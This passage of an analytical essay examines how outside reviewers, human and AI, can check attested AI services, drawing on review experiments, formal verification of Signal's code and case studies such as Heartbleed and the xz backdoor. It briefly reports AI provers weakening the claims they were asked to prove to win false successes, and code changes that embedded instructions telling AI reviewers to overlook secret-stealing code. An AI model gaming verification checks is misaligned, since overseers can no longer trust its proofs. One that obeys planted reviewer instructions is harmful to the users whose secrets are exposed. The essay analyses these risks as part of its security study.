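The experiment may not predict how well people review a real service. The code was short enough to read in one sitting. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish it, so those who did may have been unusually motivated. But most participants weren't security specialists, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

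Braz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 146 developers reviewed code with a common flaw: it failed to check its input properly. The path traversal in PCC's startup program is the same general kind of mistake. Many developers missed the flaw at first, then found it after a warning that it was there. Participants did much better when the code made a familiar attack easy to see. Without that clue, many missed the flaw even after the warning.

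Evidence from real projects is less controlled but covers far more code. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related code reviews, summarises several earlier studies. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, only 1% of review comments dealt with security. Across 3,126 open-source projects, thorough reviews were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

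### The effect of adding reviewers

If each of n reviewers has a chance p of finding a flaw, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the logging flaw, using the 3% and 46% that Braz and colleagues measured. The last column also assumes that 40% of flaws, an invented figure, are invisible to everyone in the group. Each reviewer still finds 46% of all flaws on average, or about 77% of the visible ones.

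| Reviewers | Ordinary review | Security review | Security review with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 6% | 71% | 57% |
| 5 | 14% | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | 60% |

Ten casual readers do worse than one person looking for security problems. When reviewers share blind spots, a third or fourth adds very little. If such reviewers can find only 60% of the flaws between them, adding more like them won't raise that total, but a specialist who could find half of the remaining flaws would raise it to 80%.

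Reviewers tending to miss the same flaws might explain why the number of reviewers made so little difference across the 3,126 projects. Another possibility is that difficult code both attracts more reviewers and has more flaws.

### Flaws that someone has hidden

Most of these experiments used ordinary mistakes, but a dishonest operator would choose a flaw that looks harmless. In a graduate security course in 2003, pairs of students played corrupt developers and spent two weeks hiding malicious code in a voting program of about 2,000 lines. One pair made their code activate only after a certain number of votes, because they expected testers to cast just a few. Another changed how the program compared names, so that if one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, one of the two would get all the votes and the other would disappear from the results.

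Each pair then had a week to audit two other pairs' programs. In every program but one, at least one of the two auditing pairs found the malicious code, and in about two-thirds of the programs both did. This fits the formula for independent reviewers quite well. If each pair finds the code with probability q, then q² ≈ 2/3 and q ≈ 0.82, so the probability that at least one pair finds it is 1 − 0.18² ≈ 0.97. The class was small, though, and some auditors who found the suspicious code misjudged its effect.

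The students knew the original program, knew that somebody had tampered with it, and had clean, well-commented code to read. A reviewer of an attested service may have none of these advantages and may have to read a thousand times as much code.

*The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) describes a similar exercise with Pvote, a voting program designed to be easy to verify. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner added a bug that the usual pre-election tests would miss, then told reviewers which 100 lines to search. They also warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, but to save time, they promised to truthfully answer factual questions that the reviewers could check themselves, such as how the programming language works.

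This rule would also suit audits of AI services. An auditor who suspects the operator can still question its engineers, but should rely only on answers they can check.

The Underhanded C Contest rewards programmers for malicious code that looks innocent. The malicious change can be a single character. In C, for example, == compares two values while = replaces the first with the second, and a reader can easily miss the difference. An operator who hid a leak this way could call it a typing error if someone found it. The deterrence argument is weaker for such flaws because customers may forgive what looks like a mistake.

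### Testing AI reviewers against known answers

Programs that search code for flaws are much older than today's AI models, and many follow fixed rules. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular ones, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgements of 1,080 AI-written code samples. The humans judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but only 65% of its verdicts matched the human ones. CodeQL rated 80% secure and matched the human verdicts 61% of the time, the same rate as calling every sample secure.

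AI models can also consider what a piece of code is for. Bynario's search of macOS suggests that they can find many flaws in widely used software. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many the AI missed. To measure that, testers need code whose flaws they already know.

Good tests of this kind are hard to build. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) says earlier ones relied on artificial tasks or publicly known vulnerabilities, and measured how securely AI writes code rather than how well it finds flaws. A model may also have seen a public flaw and its fix during training. The paper's own test uses real vulnerabilities. The paper also mentions Meta's ACH system, which deliberately puts faults into the company's internal code and generates tests that catch them.

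An operator could use planted flaws to measure how well people and AI review its service. Apple, for instance, could release a version of PCC's software for the VRE that contains a few unpublished flaws and is clearly marked as not a production release. *Defying the Odds* (2024), a study of software for the Solana blockchain, suggests a way to make such a test more realistic. The researchers had 35 participants review three files in a 90-minute study, didn't mention security, and mixed ordinary faults with the dangerous ones.

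The test should also count false alarms, because these can outnumber real findings even when the AI is fairly accurate. In a release with 2,000 changed functions, two of which can leak data, an AI that flags half of the dangerous functions and 1% of the others will produce about 21 warnings, one of them real. At 30 minutes each, a person could check them in 10 or 11 hours. That is about a tenth of the time needed to read a release with 20,000 changed lines, but this check would miss one of the two leaks.

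The people checking the warnings may also be new to the work. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested AI-written explanations of such warnings on 24 people, most of them in technical jobs. Fourteen had never used a tool of this kind.

### The proof about Signal's code

Formal verification, the approach that researchers applied to Intel's TDX module, can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but until recently it was too expensive for most software. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents at Google DeepMind used it on libsignal, the code library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They worked as follows:

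1. Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications, which are exact mathematical statements, in a language called Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification.
2. The researchers compiled a small program containing libsignal for ARM processors. They also used a description in Lean of what each machine instruction does.
3. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote proofs that the compiled program meets the specifications.
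4. Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, verified every step. The agents also picked out about 1% of the code for a person to look at.

The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The researchers proved ten theorems, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. One establishes forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages. Another establishes post-compromise security, which means conversations become safe again after a temporary break-in.

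The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered. To test the method, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the code. The agents proved that each faulty version broke one of the security guarantees, so the specifications were strict enough to exclude at least those bugs.

When Bruce Schneier wrote about the result in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), a reader asked who was going to read the whole proof. Nobody has to, because Lean checks it. People do need to trust the specifications and the description of the processor's instructions, which together come to about 26,000 lines. Reading these at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours, compared with about 16 years for the whole proof.

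Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, emphasise that the proof reaches down to the machine instructions, which is its most promising feature for attested services. A measurement also identifies compiled code, so a proof about the same bytes would apply to a server even if its build were not reproducible. Apple's PCC servers use chips with the same basic instruction set as the verified code, so some of this work might carry over to them.

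The method still needs a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri has said it is a long way from covering all the world's software. But Google opened the model behind it to paying developers and businesses on the day of the announcement, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*.

### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the properties in its specification and the code the researchers analysed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they checked a small command-line program for one-to-one messages, not all of libsignal. They left out group chats, key generation, multi-device use, the phone apps, and leaks through timing or power use. All ten theorems would therefore still be true if a phone app saved a readable copy of every message. The researchers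 also assumed that the underlying encryption methods are sound.

An AI service would have the same problem. A specification that required only a correctly resized photograph would accept both of Husain and Nguyen's programs, even though one secretly stored data about each picture. To exclude that program, the specification would also have to cover everything else the program produces.

Let E(x) be everything that a program writes to logs, disks or outside connections while it handles a request x, apart from the reply to the user. A strict privacy specification would require

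E(x) = E(y)

for any two requests x and y. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. The spying program would fail because it stores different numbers for different photographs. But so would an honest service that records the length of each request for billing. The specification therefore needs exceptions, and someone has to judge whether each exception reveals too much. PCC's logs recorded how many tokens each prompt contained, for example, and a specification could allow or forbid this.

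The proof would also depend on anything outside the program, such as GPU firmware or the settings file that could have made WhatsApp's servers run extra code. If the specification assumed that these behave correctly, the proof would not reveal it if they didn't.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents proved 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a compression library, and exposed a case in which the C language doesn't define what the code should do. One part of the code alone took 1,595 sessions. Humans kept the final decision on every specification.

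One reason to keep that control is that an AI may change the claim it was asked to prove in order to get a proof accepted. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes checks that researchers had to add to block false successes. The checks reject any change that weakens the claim or adds to the code that people must trust. They catch only the tricks the researchers thought of, and the researchers acknowledge that an AI could find another.

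It is also harder to prove something about existing code than about code written with a proof in mind. In *Vero* (2026), an AI agent proved all 250 specifications across five cases when it could write its own version of the program, but only 201 when it had to use fixed code. The lower figure is more relevant to outside reviewers, who have to take the operator's code as it is. Operators could make proofs easier by writing their most sensitive components with proofs in mind.

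Some faults need other methods. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) combined proofs with three kinds of tests, including measurements of whether a program's running time reveals a secret. A reviewer of an AI service could, for example, prove properties of the log filter and then test the whole system in the VRE for leaks that the proof doesn't cover.

### Who can check an attested service with AI

AI makes it realistic for a small group to examine every release. A privacy charity or a corporate customer could have a model compare each new PCC binary with the previous one and list the changes that affect prompts or logs. Models can also help explain binaries that lack symbols, work that used to require scarce specialists. If the price of an audit fell from $200,000 to $2,000, one interested organisation could pay for it alone.

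Somebody still has to decide to run an AI review, confirm its findings and publish the results, even when the AI finds nothing. A report of a clean result would need to name the code release, the model and the instructions, since an AI review with a short, vague prompt might be no better than an ordinary human review.

Licences could also restrict the use of AI reviewers. Apple lets people use its corecrypto source only on devices they own or control, and sending the code to a cloud AI service would copy it to someone else's computers. If the PCC licence has a similar condition, reviewers might have to run a model on their own machines or ask Apple for permission.

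AI doesn't give outsiders access to code that an operator withholds, such as the binaries of Google's Private AI Compute. The design in *Attestable Audit*, which lets an AI reviewer examine private code, would partly solve this problem if operators adopted it.

Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one flaw they can exploit. They can also try to manipulate the AI reviewers. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported on six proposed changes to the code of two digital wallets, Vizor and Zingo. The changes contained code to steal users' secrets, along with instructions for AI reviewers to overlook it. None was merged.

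A dishonest operator could test its hidden flaws against public AI models before releasing them. Even if the best public model catches 90% of such flaws, an operator who writes 20 different versions can expect it to miss about two. The operator could then release one of those, and anyone who checked the code with the same model would probably find nothing. An archive of old releases would make this riskier, because newer models could check the old code and the operator can't test against models that don't exist yet.

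## The record of other software opened to inspection

Apple announced PCC only in 2024, so attested AI services have too short a history to show how outside review works over many years. The table instead covers five cases from older software in which outsiders had some access to the code and something still went wrong. The last column uses the five stages of a release: recorded, made available, examined, reported on in public and acted upon.

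| Software | Who found the problem | What led them to it | Time until they found it | Main stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post's e-voting system | Three outside researchers | A release of the source that the law required | About a month | Examined |
| Huawei's network equipment | A British centre with full-time reviewers | An attempt to match source to binaries | Within about a year of the centre's opening | Made available |
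| OpenSSL, with the Heartbleed flaw | A Google employee, then a Finnish company | A code review, and work on a testing tool | Two years | Examined |
| xz, with a deliberate backdoor | A software developer | Slow logins | About a month | Made available |
| Signal's server | Users | No new code on GitHub | 11 months at most | Made available |

These cases include only flaws that somebody found, so typical discovery times are probably longer.

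### Switzerland's e-voting system

A Swiss federal ordinance requires public review of e-voting systems above a certain scale. The source code must be free and easy to get online, and anyone may study, change, compile and run it and publish what they find. Swiss Post wanted to offer a system made by Scytl to all voters in participating cantons, so it released the source in February 2019. According to Tech Monitor, the system had already been through several audits, and Swiss Post offered up to 150,000 Swiss francs for major vulnerabilities.

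In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (12 March 2019), Lewis, Pereira and Teague described a way to alter votes without detection. Lewis worked for a Canadian research society, and the other two were university researchers.

The flaw was in the shuffle. Before anyone counts the votes, several servers mix the encrypted ballots in turn, so that nobody can link a ballot to a voter. A dishonest server could replace ballots while mixing them, so each server has to produce a mathematical proof that it hasn't. The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number m in advance and shouldn't be able to change it later. In simplified form, it publishes

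C = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public numbers and r is a random number that hides m. The envelope stays sealed only if nobody knows the number x for which h = gˣ. Scytl's code created these public numbers by picking random exponents and raising a known number to those powers, so whoever ran the code could work out x.

Suppose x is 3, and a server has committed to m = 5 with r = 4. It published g⁵ × h⁴, which equals g⁵⁺¹², or g¹⁷. The server can later claim that m was 2 and r was 5, because g² × h⁵ equals g²⁺¹⁵, which is also g¹⁷. A server that can do this could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

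The usual remedy is to derive the public numbers from a hash of some agreed text, so that nobody knows the exponents, and to have every verifier repeat the calculation. Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that Scytl's software already contained code for generating the numbers properly but didn't use it. As far as they know, none of the official auditors noticed. The specification also described the insecure method, so an auditor who compared it with the program would have found that they agreed. Scytl also had a formal proof of security, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound.

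The researchers say they were a small team, new to the code, and inspected only a small fraction of it. They still found several independent ways to fake a correct result. The auditors probably lacked the right expertise more than they lacked time, since this flaw is easy to miss without knowing what the commitments need.

Swiss Post's non-disclosure agreement banned researchers from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it, so the owners might have delayed publication by sending another message. Lewis (2019) explained in a talk that the team signed nothing and contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. They didn't need to sign because copies of the code were already circulating online.

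The last stage worked well in this case. Swiss Post suspended its e-voting, and no canton used the system in the May referendum or the October elections. Publication also helped voters in New South Wales, Australia. The state was in the middle of an election when it learned that its voting software, from the same supplier, shared one of the flaws. That code had not been open to public review. The authorities installed an emergency patch during the election, according to the Open Privacy Research Society's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*.

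In June 2019 the Swiss government postponed plans to make e-voting a regular way to vote. It revised the e-voting ordinance in 2022, and the Federal Chancellery now hires the main independent examiners of Swiss Post's system. Swiss Post no longer chooses them, which removes one of the main weaknesses of commissioned audits.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010, because the British government saw risks in using a Chinese company's equipment in important phone networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre decided which products it examined. At the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues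 to British phone companies.

If 30 of the staff each spent 220 days a year on reviews, the centre did 6,600 person-days of work a year. That is more than 50 times what NCC Group spent on WhatsApp's message summaries, but the centre had many more products to examine.

Even with this much effort, the reviewers couldn't be confident that the software in British networks was built from the source code they read. The board's 2020 report traces the problem to 2011, when the centre first tried to match the two. That attempt failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it since 2017. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British phone company could use that version. A year later the centre had matched eight builds.

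Much of the difficulty came from the way Huawei built its software. It compiled programs in virtual machines that contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools could produce different binaries from the same source, and components with apparently identical version numbers had significantly different contents. Huawei also kept many versions of each product in use. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators had five versions of its 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse all five.

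Matching source to binaries didn't improve the code. The board pointed out in 2019 that such a match gives no assurance of quality or security. In its 2021 report, the board noted Huawei's commitment to matching builds for all carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020, but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

The last stage sometimes failed as well. Some serious flaws the centre had reported were still present in newer versions. In 2019, while repairing one set of flaws, Huawei added a command that could turn off other protections. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and didn't believe the Chinese state had caused them.

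### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. In December 2011 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

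Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, writes that a German graduate student made the Heartbleed mistake while working as an unpaid volunteer, and that a British consultant approved the change. Thousands of large companies used the library, but none reviewed the code after its release. Each could reasonably have hoped that another would do it, which is the free-rider problem again. The flaw was also simple, and the repair only had to compare two lengths, so a lack of readers explains the delay in finding it better than a lack of skill does.

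The faulty version came out on 14 March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that the flaw affected between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections, including at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites. Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* says that Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, during a source code review.

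The Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw about two weeks later, before Mehta's discovery was public. Eronen (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, confirms that the company found it independently while adding features to its testing tools. Two people can therefore report a flaw at nearly the same time even after everyone has missed it for years. This makes it a little more plausible that somebody else had already reported the macOS flaw Mysk reported, as Apple told them.

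Repairs depended on thousands of separate administrators. The 500 most popular sites all patched their servers within 48 hours of the announcement. Among the top million sites, 3% of those with encrypted connections were still vulnerable almost two months later. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic records from four sites and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it.

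Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL money and attention. A year later, eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* reported that some OpenSSL developers were receiving funding, more people were examining the code, and the latest update alone contained 12 security fixes. Some of the flaws it fixed had probably been in the code for years too.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Version 5.6.0 came out in late February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March, and both contained a backdoor, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported. It targeted the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

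The attacker hid most of the backdoor in the project's public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, which Linux distributions download to build their own versions. Someone who read the repository would have found no code that used the files, though a very careful reader might have wondered why no test used them.

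Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he found the xz backdoor. He is a software developer who says he is not a security researcher. He noticed that logins on some of his Linux systems were using a lot of processor time. In his demonstration, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then, few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions, and most of those had done so only in pre-release systems. The backdoor could have spread much further if it had run faster.

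A reproducible build would not have exposed the xz backdoor to someone who started from the packaged release, because the rebuilt binary would have contained it too. Someone who built from the repository would have got a different binary and could have asked why. The AI-written proofs about parts of xz's library, liblzma, would not have ruled out this attack, because they concern the source code and the attacker's script added code during the build.

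The release therefore didn't match the reviewable source, which is a failure of the second stage. Examination failed too, because nobody raised the alarm about the disguised files, even though they were public. The attacker also planned for investigators by making the backdoor stay inactive when it detected certain debugging tools and, in version 5.6.1, removing the names of some of its functions.

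### Signal's missing server code

Signal publishes the code of its messaging server, but in April 2020 it stopped updating the public copy. Users discussed this on forums, and on 13 March 2021 someone opened a complaint about it on GitHub. More than three weeks later, Signal still hadn't answered, according to Android Police's *It looks like Signal isn't as open source as you thought* (2021).

Signal then published hundreds of changes at once, and the public version number jumped from 3.21 to 5.48. XDA Developers' *Signal updates public server code* (2021) quotes Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's chief executive, who explained a few days later that overlapping releases had made it awkward to publish at any one moment, and that Signal didn't want spammers to read its new defences straight away. He promised to publish changes more promptly. SecurityWeek reported that Signal later planned to keep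 the code of one spam-fighting component private and publish only its interfaces.

Marlinspike also argued that the delay had "no security consequence". The app's source is public, outsiders can rebuild it exactly, and its design doesn't require users to trust the server. This is a good defence of Signal, at least for the contents of messages, but an AI operator couldn't use it because its server has to read each prompt.

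Noticing the lapse took no expertise, since GitHub shows the date of every change. But users couldn't tell which version the server was running or how many versions they had missed.

### What attestation changes

Attestation solves part of the Huawei centre's problem. A phone can confirm that a server is running exactly the binary that reviewers examined, and a transparency log would have listed all five versions of the base station. But reviewers who read PCC's source code can't rebuild the binary from it, so, like the centre, they can't be sure the two match.

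A lapse like Signal's would also be easier to measure. An operator couldn't run a year of releases without recording them in its transparency log. It could still withhold the code, but anyone could count the releases whose code was missing and see how long each was overdue.

Operators of attested services can repair flaws faster than OpenSSL's users did. Apple, for example, controls all of its PCC servers and doesn't have to persuade thousands of administrators to update them.

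Attestation would not have helped against the xz backdoor, any more than it would against a logging bug. Freund found the backdoor because he could run the software on his own machine, time it and take it apart. PCC researchers can do the same in the VRE, but the public can't do it with Google's Private AI Compute. An extra half-second is also harder to notice in an AI service, where response times vary from prompt to prompt.

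Attestation doesn't supply reviewers either. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* cites the xz backdoor as evidence that openness doesn't guarantee security, but maintains that openness is much better than blind trust. OpenSSL went unread although thousands of companies depended on it and were free to change it. Only Apple runs PCC, and the code's licence doesn't let other companies build products from it, so even fewer people have a business reason to read it. Shared components such as vLLM are more like OpenSSL because they have many users, each of whom could leave the reading to someone else.

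The Swiss system had advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. The researchers could study one version before the authorities approved it for wider use, and the cantons could go back to paper when it failed. An AI service may replace its software every week while people are using it. The legal arrangements would be easier to copy. Swiss law requires publication, protects the right to publish findings, and makes a public authority responsible for hiring examiners. The operators of these attested AI services appear to publish under terms they set themselves.
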